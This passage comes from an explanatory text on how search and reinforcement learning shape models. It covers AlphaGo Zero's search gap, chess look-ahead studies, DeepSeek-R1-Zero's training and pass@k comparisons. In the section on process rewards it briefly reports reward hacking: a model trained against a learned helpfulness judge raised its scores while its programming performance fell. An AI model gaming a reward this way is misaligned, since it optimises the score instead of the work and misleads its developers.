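The trained network played much worse without search than with it, so its weights did not hold everything the search could find. Silver and colleagues measured the difference after a longer run of 40 days with a larger network. They entered the network in a tournament as a separate player that used no search and always chose its most probable move. Its Elo rating was 3,055. With 5 seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185.

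Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues made a similar comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They tested AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same method.

| Program | Network alone | With search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 5 seconds per move) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
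| AlphaZero (chess, 400 simulations) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (400 simulations) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

The Go and chess ratings come from different pools of players, so only the gaps between ratings can be compared across games. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. If the usual formula held over a gap as large as 2,130 points, AlphaGo Zero's network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

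Much of the program's strength therefore never entered the weights. The network alone was still strong. Its Elo rating of 3,055 was close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which searched with 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion.

The gap also overstates how poorly the network learned to match the searches it was trained on. The tournament search ran for over twelve times as long per move as those searches. It also used the final network, so its results were never part of the training data. The Hex results suggest that another round of training would close some of the gap, and that the search would then pull ahead again.

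The best chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a 2026 study of language models and chess, cites April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, both running with search. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, relies on a classical tree search.

### Stored results or look-ahead?

A network that plays well without an external search might hold only stored results, or it might also look ahead internally, and its rating doesn't show which.

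Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to copy the judgments of a search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, searching for 50 milliseconds per estimate. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, they ran the network once for each legal move and took the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

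Against human players in fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Less than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, and nearly every full game soon reaches a new position, so the network had not simply memorized answers. But in a tournament between programs, its rating was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the Stockfish searches it had learned from.

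A network that copies judgments without a plan can fail to finish a won game. When several moves all led to a certain win, this network rated them about equally and sometimes switched between ways of winning instead of following one to checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues had to consult Stockfish in such positions.

A large collection of general rules of thumb could still produce good play on new positions. To find out whether Leela's network does anything more, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined its internal activity as it ran without external search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. Its developers trained it to imitate searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it is a product of distillation.

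The researchers selected 22,500 difficult puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In a typical example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can capture it, the pawn takes it, and a White rook then moves to give checkmate. A network that looks ahead should have information about the rook's destination before it plays the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered version in which the solution no longer worked. They copied the internal numbers for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much the network's preference for the correct move fell. When they did this about two thirds of the way through the network, for the square where the player's second move lands (the rook move in the example), the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took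 the square with the largest effect in each puzzle from the 61 with no special role, and the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a possible route for this information. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often sent information from the destination of the later move back to that of the first. Blocking this connection, one of about 1.5 million, substantially reduced the network's preference for the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple program trained to read the network's internal numbers predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of program on a copy of the network with random weights.

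Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play in each puzzle, and they use "search" only for a process that compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of such a comparison in the same network. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also detected faint information about the seventh move in a sequence, counting both players' moves.

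The network sometimes finds the right move and then rejects it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most of them involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet, safe move. When they pushed the network's internal activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

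Part of the Elo gap reflects strength that was inside the network but didn't affect its choice of move. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value forecast rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. Even a search one move deep, guided by those forecasts, would probably have corrected many of the mistakes.

The evidence from chess therefore suggests that Leela's network combines look-ahead with general habits of play. The network learned some look-ahead even though its training examples contained only the search's conclusions, not the steps that led to them. This look-ahead is short, and the general habits can override it. It is also unclear how often the network uses it, because the researchers chose positions in which look-ahead should matter. Networks may also learn to look ahead in other games. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies from 2025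 and 2026 that found planning in networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

### Tree search compared with sampling

RLVR also fits the pattern of expert iteration, but its expert is much simpler, just the model and a verifier. The verifier picks out the correct attempts in a group, which gives the model something better than its usual output to learn from. But the verifier can only select from solutions the model has already written in full, while a tree search can assemble a sequence of good moves that the network would almost never have played in a row.

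For example, suppose a problem requires ten correct steps and a policy gets each one right 30% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.3¹⁰, so sampling would take about 170,000 attempts on average to find one solution. A search that could immediately recognize a correct step would take about three tries per step, or 33 in all. Real searches can't evaluate steps perfectly, but the example shows how much evaluating unfinished work can reduce the number of tries needed.

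AlphaGo Zero's value forecast provides this ability. The program also uses the rules of Go to compute exactly which position follows each move, and it never has more than 362 options, including a pass. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and in plain RLVR the verifier can check only the final answer. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and gave it up.

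The training signals also differ. When AlphaGo Zero's network learns from a search, the push on each move's score is q(a) − p(a). For move C in the earlier example, the push is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Under the plain policy gradient, a move this rare would get only a small push, however good it was. Once the tree search has found a rare move, the network can learn it quickly, which counteracts the tendency of common solutions to crowd out rare ones.

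Self-play also keeps the difficulty matched to the program's strength. However strong the program becomes, one side wins each game and the other loses, so every finished game provides a useful result. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as a model improves.

Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE on Hex, starting both from the same network, which had been trained by imitation. Expert iteration learned faster and produced stronger networks for the same number of network evaluations, and its results varied little between runs. They think ordinary reinforcement learning requires too much of the network, which has to discover good plans as well as generalize from them.

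The first AlphaGo is in some ways a better comparison for RLVR than AlphaGo Zero. Its policy network learned to predict human moves and then improved by policy gradient, much as a language model learns from human writing before RLVR trains it on problems. AlphaGo Zero shows that search during training can create an ability in a network that starts with random weights. This doesn't show that RLVR can do the same, because RLVR has no tree search and starts with a pretrained model.

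### Passing a game search on to a language model

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) tried to give a language model the benefit of the stronger kind of search. They trained separate game-playing programs based on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how a game unfolds. These programs played board games against themselves, running 50 simulations at each recorded position. The researchers saved the chosen move, each move's share of visits, the estimated values and some of the continuations.

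A program then replayed each continuation under the rules of the game and discarded any record it could not reproduce. It turned the rest into written explanations that compare the chosen move with an alternative, describe a likely reply if there is one, and end with the move chosen. Further questions tested whether the language model could read the board, for example by asking it to list the legal moves.

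The language model learned from this material in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated the written explanations. In the other method, it wrote its own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that could see the explanation. Shi and colleagues used a similar method, in which the model learned from a copy that had seen a worked solution.

Training on these records raised the win rate of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 15% to 45% in games it had not practiced. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although it had trained only on games. The size of the gain varied between models. Because the comparison is with a base model that had no further training, part of the improvement may come from learning to write orderly working and mark a final answer clearly.

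This method uses only half of expert iteration. The language model learns from a fixed game-playing expert but never guides a new search, so distillation happens only once, whereas AlphaGo Zero became strong by repeating the cycle. No tree search explores the steps of a mathematical argument, so the improvement in mathematics has to come from something that carries over from games, such as comparing alternatives before choosing one.

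## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: long reasoning from a right-or-wrong reward

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model shares part of its name and method with AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, while R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared online in January 2025 and in *Nature* that September, describes both R1-Zero and its better-known successor, R1.

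### Five million attempts and a simple reward

The pretraining text came from web pages and e-books and included a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers think this exposed the base model to plenty of worked reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among. They noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though they had not deliberately included text written by other AI models.

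During reinforcement learning, a program gave the model one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. The model also received a short instruction to reason first and then answer. Neither the instruction nor the rewards favored a particular way of reasoning.

Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, that comes to 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Training ran on 512 graphics processors for about eight days and cost roughly $200,000 at rental prices, not counting the base model.

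The training used GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the researchers set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 updates. At that β, the penalized optimum multiplies a correct path's weight by e^1000, so the penalty can hardly have limited what R1-Zero learned. Its learning was limited instead by what the model happened to write in those 5.3 million attempts. When the researchers later trained R1, they set the clipping limit to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, because a tight limit discarded the learning signal from many tokens.

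### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search and process rewards

DeepSeek also tried a search closer to AlphaGo's. The researchers had a model divide its solutions into marked steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps. A pretrained value model judged unfinished solutions. They trained both models on the search results and repeated the cycle, as in expert iteration.

The cycle did not keep improving the model. Text can continue in so many ways that the researchers had to limit the number of continuations from each point, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre options. They also struggled to train a good value model, which AlphaGo's progress had depended on. This was partly because the final result of long reasoning is hard to predict from a partial solution, since the model may correct a mistake later. Tree search did improve answers when the researchers used it after training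 with a fixed value model, so the failure was in repeatedly training the model on the search results.

Process rewards, which score each step of a solution, had other problems. In general reasoning, it is often unclear where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels would have taken too much work. Training against a learned judge can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model finds outputs that score well without being good. DeepSeek saw this happen when it trained against a learned model of helpfulness. The helpfulness scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The researchers found process rewards useful for ranking finished attempts, but not useful enough in training to justify the extra computation. They add that their failures don't prove that either method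 is unworkable.

### How much of the gain came from training

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, the model's accuracy soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels. It already solved about 55% of the hardest problems when training began, and this rose to 90%.

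The starting figure of 15.6% probably makes the gain look larger than it was. DeepSeek also built V3, an ordinary chat model, from the same base model, using supervised fine-tuning and more conventional reinforcement learning. V3 scored 39.2% on the same examination, still nearly 39 points below R1-Zero. Memorized answers probably don't explain this gap, because on the 2025 examination, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved about 75% of the problems and V3 about 22%.

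The wording around a question can greatly change a base model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on five sets of problems. It averaged 0.0% with DeepSeek's instruction and 38.2% with no instruction. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version by reinforcement learning with different prompts. This model started at about 8% with DeepSeek's instruction and 33% with none, and given suitable training questions it reached around 40% either way. The apparent gain from reinforcement learning was therefore 32 points or 7, depending on the prompt. Most of the 32-point gain came from restoring an ability that the prompt had disrupted.

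This criticism is weaker for R1-Zero itself, because Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's instruction suited V3-Base. Without the instruction, the model tended to continue the question instead of answering it.

### Longer answers

R1-Zero's responses grew during training from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning by itself to spend more time on a problem. Length and accuracy both jumped after 8,200 updates, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

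Liu and colleagues found another, less interesting cause that could make answers longer. GRPO, as first published, divides each attempt's contribution to the update by the attempt's length in tokens. If two attempts fail, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 10,000, each token in the longer one is penalized a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones.

To measure the effect, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version that leaves out both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Responses became longer as rewards rose in both cases. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the gains had slowed, while the corrected version limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. How far this applies to R1-Zero is unclear, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each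 attempt as a whole and does not show the division by length.

Some of the extra length does seem useful. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. These figures count only attempts that ended in a correct answer, so long failed attempts cannot explain the difference.

### The "aha moment" and its critics

The best-known passage in *DeepSeek-R1* comes from a partly trained version of R1-Zero. The model was solving an equation with nested square roots and had squared it twice when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and repeated the same first step. The paper describes this as an aha moment for the researchers too, and as a sign that reinforcement learning can lead a model to discover advanced strategies.

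They also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. Responses also became much longer, so the count would have risen even if the model had used these words at a constant rate. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after update 8,000. The researchers raised the limit on response length at about that point, which may partly explain the change.

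Critics object that pretraining had already produced this behavior. Liu and colleagues tested V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, on 500 MATH questions and found a fair amount of it. The base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in one response and "Aha!" about a trigonometric identity in another. Nearly all the other base models they tested behaved similarly.

Other researchers have looked for the origin of the behavior in pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tests whether models can recover when given reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait". Models showed some ability to do this throughout pretraining. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which follows "wait" through the training of related models, reports that Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found reflection latent in the pretrained Qwen2.5 models. Gandhi and colleagues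 also categorized such behavior, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) adapts their categories into backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. These categories are more informative than word counts because a model can check a result without writing "wait".

Reinforcement learning may still have changed the behavior. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B reflects on its own work far less often than a version trained on R1's outputs. In the training run described in *SRPO* (2025), checking and backtracking were rare at first and gradually increased. By 2026, researchers had tried the R1-Zero approach on models with about a trillion parameters and again reported that self-verification emerged. *Inherited, Not Invented* points out that their report does not include how often the base model already verified its own work, so readers cannot tell whether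 the behavior emerged during training or only became more frequent.

Another suspicion is that recent base models learned long reasoning from reasoning models' outputs on the web. DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had fine-tuned. So the method doesn't need a base model that has seen such outputs, although this one had seen a lot of mathematics.

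That seems to matter more than size alone. In DeepSeek's early experiments, base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters gained little on AIME. Their responses became repetitive as they grew longer, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large model. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which also has 7 billion parameters, did improve. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B gained very little from reinforcement learning until they gave it more pretraining on mathematics.

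### What the objection leaves standing

The critics' evidence undermines the claim that reinforcement learning invented self-checking, but it doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. V3-Base already wrote "wait" and "Aha" when its accuracy on AIME was 15.6%. Self-checking helps little if it comes at the wrong moment or leads to another mistake. A hard problem may also require several corrections, so making each one more reliable can greatly raise the chance of solving the whole problem, as with Wang and colleagues' chains of operations.

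It is also unclear how much reflection contributes. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. This is weak evidence against the value of reflection, because a model that checks its work mainly on difficult problems would show the same pattern even if checking helped.

DeepSeek's position is closer to the critics' than its account of the aha moment suggests. Its researchers conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power bring out that potential.

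Whether training gave the model new abilities depends on what V3-Base could do with more attempts, which we can't infer from its accuracy of 15.6%. R1 solves 90.0% of the AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts, but V3-Base's AIME entry is blank in DeepSeek's table comparing the two models.

### Teaching the results to other models

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero and had people and a language model rewrite them in a more natural style. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of the results before further rounds of training. R1's conversational tone, with its frequent "I", comes largely from this rewriting. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid style reflects the company's engineering and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

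This procedure also tested, more or less by accident, whether the products of the search can travel as text. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base twice, once on the rewritten solutions and later on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions sampled from a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. These are the AIME 2024 scores:

| Version of V3-Base | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At the start of R1-Zero's training | 15.6% |
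| R1-Zero, after reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuned on thousands of rewritten solutions | 59.0% |
| Fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand written examples reproduced about 70% of R1-Zero's gain, and fine-tuning on a larger set reproduced all of it. Neither fine-tuned model had done any trial and error of its own yet. Reinforcement learning had found good solutions in one copy of the network, and imitating them was enough to pass the benefit to another copy.

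DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune smaller models from other developers. It also gave one of those base models, Qwen2.5-32B, its own course of reinforcement learning, with more than 10,000 updates on mathematics, code and science questions. Both versions took the same tests, which included graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench):

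| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled version scored 72.6%, so a network of this size can hold the skills that score requires. Reinforcement learning from the same starting weights did not find them, at least not in 10,000 updates, so its result reflects a limit of the search rather than of the network's capacity. R1 started from a base model about twenty times larger, which gave reinforcement learning better attempts to select from. The comparison doesn't separate what R1's search found from what V3-Base could already do, because the 800,000 examples contain both. The scores also come from single attempts, so they don't measure coverage.

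### Re-distillation with a thousand examples

Chen, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, tested how few examples it takes. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and logic puzzles in which every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which from their statements.

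They first fine-tuned the base model on 763 of R1's correct solutions. The model started to write "Wait" and "Let me check", but its accuracy stayed below 5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it above 80%. Next they fine-tuned the original base model on about a thousand of the trained model's solutions, a step they call re-distillation. The resulting model matched the trained model without any reinforcement learning of its own. The base model did much worse when they fine-tuned it on R1's solutions to the same questions.

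Fine-tuning on 690 of R1's solutions lowered accuracy on MATH from 23.8% to 18.4%. Reinforcement learning raised every version tested to nearly 60%, whether or not it had been fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Re-distillation with 500 examples was enough for the base model to match the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

These results make the aha moment harder to interpret. The small model easily learned to copy R1's reflective phrases, but at first they didn't help it. Starting with these habits made later reinforcement learning much more successful on the logic puzzles, where a solver often has to retract an assumption, but gave no advantage on MATH.

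Chen and colleagues explain the difference between good and bad examples with the dot product of gradients introduced earlier. They define the effect of an example as

effect = (average of R ∇log π over test problems) · (∇log π of the example)

The first gradient is the direction that raises test accuracy fastest, and the second is the direction in which fine-tuning on the example moves the weights. An example is useful if the two point the same way. Whether they do depends on the model being trained as well as the quality of the solution. Assuming small updates, the analysis implies that reinforcement learning moves a model toward writing examples with a large effect. R1's solutions are correct, but fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a thousand of them may move its weights in a less useful direction than fine-tuning it on solutions from a similar model.

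How well the products of the search transfer therefore depends on the model that receives them. They transferred almost intact between copies of V3-Base, and a thousand examples were enough to transfer them between copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. To transfer them from R1 to other base models, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, about 4.3 billion tokens of text, but it did not look for the smallest number that would work. Re-distillation has so far been tested only on logic puzzles and school mathematics, with a single small model.

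Such a small amount of text can produce the gain, which suggests that the base model already had most of what it needed. Chen and colleagues make a related point about information. A right-or-wrong verdict provides at most one bit, and less if the outcome is predictable. When the model succeeds 90% of the time, a verdict provides about 0.47 bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million verdicts therefore contained at most about 0.7 megabytes of information. That is far too little to convey a large body of mathematics, which must have come from pretraining. But it may be plenty for deciding which of a model's existing habits to use and when.

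## Base and trained models compared over hundreds of attempts

DeepSeek's figures don't show whether R1-Zero learned to solve problems that its base model could not. Yue and colleagues tested this on smaller open models, giving each model many attempts at each problem. They published their paper in April 2025, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it later that year. On the first attempt, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. After tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models had usually overtaken them.

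### The models and the tests

For mathematics, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained by GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They added two trained models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six problem sets ranged from GSM8K's grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. Each model usually made 128 attempts per problem on the larger sets and 1,024 on the smaller ones.

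The researchers also tested two models that other developers had trained to write programs, and trained a model themselves to solve geometry problems with diagrams. In both cases, the starting models had already been through some fine-tuning after pretraining, so the comparisons isolate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

The base and trained versions of each model got the same prompt, with no worked examples. Base models often respond badly to an unfamiliar prompt, so this may exaggerate the trained models' lead on the first attempt. It can't explain why the base models catch up with more attempts, because the prompt puts them at a disadvantage.

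### Ahead on the first attempt, behind after hundreds

On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model had solved about 24 more questions than its trained version after 128 attempts, a lead of about 9 percentage points. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B started out almost 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them too with more attempts.

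Yue and colleagues also list which AIME problems the 7-billion-parameter models solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On Minerva, training increased both the number of questions the model almost always answered correctly and the number it never answered correctly.

To see how this develops, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same source:

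| GRPO updates | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Each update used 128 problems, so 450 updates took the model through the practice set about 29 times. Between updates 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 on new ones. Much of the later gain was therefore specific to problems the model had seen repeatedly. Coverage fell on both sets over the same period, and most of the loss on new problems came late.

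The team also compared six training algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate the baseline. On the new problems, the trained models had accuracies between 23.8% and 28.1%, at least 41 points below the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as a practical ceiling and conclude that current algorithms leave most of its potential unused. On MATH-500, an easier set, the gap was 21 to 23 points.

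The size of the gap is less surprising given how few attempts the model had made at each practice problem. The GRPO result comes from update 150, when the model had made about 77 attempts per problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, 77 attempts will most likely include no success to reinforce.

This experiment also weakens the claim that base models always overtake trained models given enough attempts. On MATH-500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%) than the base model (96.2%). On the new competition problems, three of the six beat the base model by less than a percentage point. Trained models did clearly worse only with longer training on the same 2,000 problems.

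Changing the settings didn't remove the effect. Using 32 attempts per problem in each update instead of 8 raised pass@128 a little. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The researchers also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads its choices more widely, until its entropy matched the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts, so lower entropy can't be the whole cause.

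Distillation, by contrast, put DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. But this model was trained on a very large collection of R1's written solutions, so comparing it with models trained by reinforcement learning is uneven. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *The Invisible Leash?* by applying supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the same base model with the same problems. On Minerva, reinforcement learning gave 40.8% accuracy and fine-tuning 36.0%. But after 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model had solved 66.9% of the questions, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement learning model 55.2%.

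### Were the base models guessing?

As calculated in the first section, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem 64% of the time. Over 30 problems, that comes to about 19 solved by luck, as many as the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved. Real models don't guess uniformly, and their wrong answers tend to repeat, so luck probably helps them much less. Even so, a count of AIME problems solved at least once is weak evidence of reasoning.

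Lucky guesses could also favor the base model, and might explain part of why the curves cross. A model that gives more different answers is more likely to hit the right one by accident. Wu and colleagues measured the variety of final answers on AIME 2024 for DAPO-32B and its base model, a pair from the original comparison. Their entropy figures are equivalent to about 11 equally common answers per problem for the base model and 3 for the trained one.

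Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model occasionally got right without any working, which left 18. The base model had solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of attempts. They set one aside as unclear and found sound reasoning for five of the other six.

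These checks cover few problems, and one of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints in full contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four listed items. The base model sets up the right equation, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model still gets the correct answer of 73. It found the method rather than guessing at random, but a careful marker wouldn't call the solution correct.

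*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Another language model grades the reasoning, checking each solution several times. The researchers read many solutions themselves and found that the base model, again Qwen2.5-32B, often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its ordinary pass@k.

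But an automatic judge also makes mistakes, and they accumulate over many attempts. If it wrongly accepts 1% of solutions with flawed reasoning, a problem with 100 correct answers reached by such reasoning has a 63% chance of counting as properly solved.

Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on three programming tests, and this is their best answer to the worry about guessing, because luck matters much less in programming. They publish details for a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, of which the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20. The trained model failed four problems that the starting model had solved, and solved one that it hadn't. Those numbers are too small to prove much on their own, but a later test with many more attempts points the same way.

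### How far the evidence for "already present" goes

The claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths goes further than the claim about coverage. Two models can solve the same problem by different routes. To compare the routes themselves, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text y with T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

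A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower values mean better prediction. The team picked two AIME problems at random and had the base and trained models write 16 responses to each. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was about the same as on the more predictable of its own responses. By this measure, the trained model wrote the kind of text that the base model already tended to write.

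Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one choice to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. Compared with a certain choice, this makes the whole solution 10,000 times less likely but raises its perplexity by less than 1%. The result therefore fits the claim that RLVR adds no new paths, but it would look much the same if training had added a decisive idea that the base model almost never produces.

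### ProRL: more updates and more kinds of task

One reply is that these models had trained too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued this at the same NeurIPS conference, using a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes the method and its successor, which ran for 2,000 and 3,000 updates respectively, compared with the usual few hundred for open models. The training covered five kinds of task.

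The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on R1's solutions. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report on long training from the same model, lists gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

Long training tends to break down when a model's choices become too uniform. ProRL counters this with a higher clipping limit of 28%, and it discards problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail. It also uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, but it resets the reference to the current model every 200 to 500 updates.

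The penalty limits how far the model can move in each stage, but with resets it doesn't limit how far the model can move overall. By the earlier formula, a correct path's weight grows by a factor of e^{1/β} at the penalized optimum. If training reached that optimum, reset the reference model and started again, the weight would grow by the same factor again, for a total factor of e^{n/β} after n stages. With β = 0.5 and a starting success rate of 5%, the success rate would be 28% after one stage, 74% after two and 95.5% after three.

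NVIDIA reports that both pass@1 and pass@k rose over thousands of updates, and that the model trained with ProRL solved tasks on which the starting model had failed "even with aggressive sampling". The company also cites the trained model's smaller overlap with pretraining text as a sign of real innovation. This is weaker evidence, because a model can produce new wording without new reasoning.

### A retest with up to 16,384 attempts

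Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with its starting model again, using far more attempts. Four of ProRL's authors took part, so this isn't an independent check, although the results are less favorable to ProRL than NVIDIA's own account. The researchers included puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks, and concentrated on those the ProRL paper had described as hard for the starting model.

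The team soon found that some of the starting model's failures were formatting errors. For example, it wrote fractions in mathematical typesetting code when the verifier required a plain "a/b", or left spaces in a string of letters. ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym and usually used the right format. The team clarified the instructions and accepted more answer formats.

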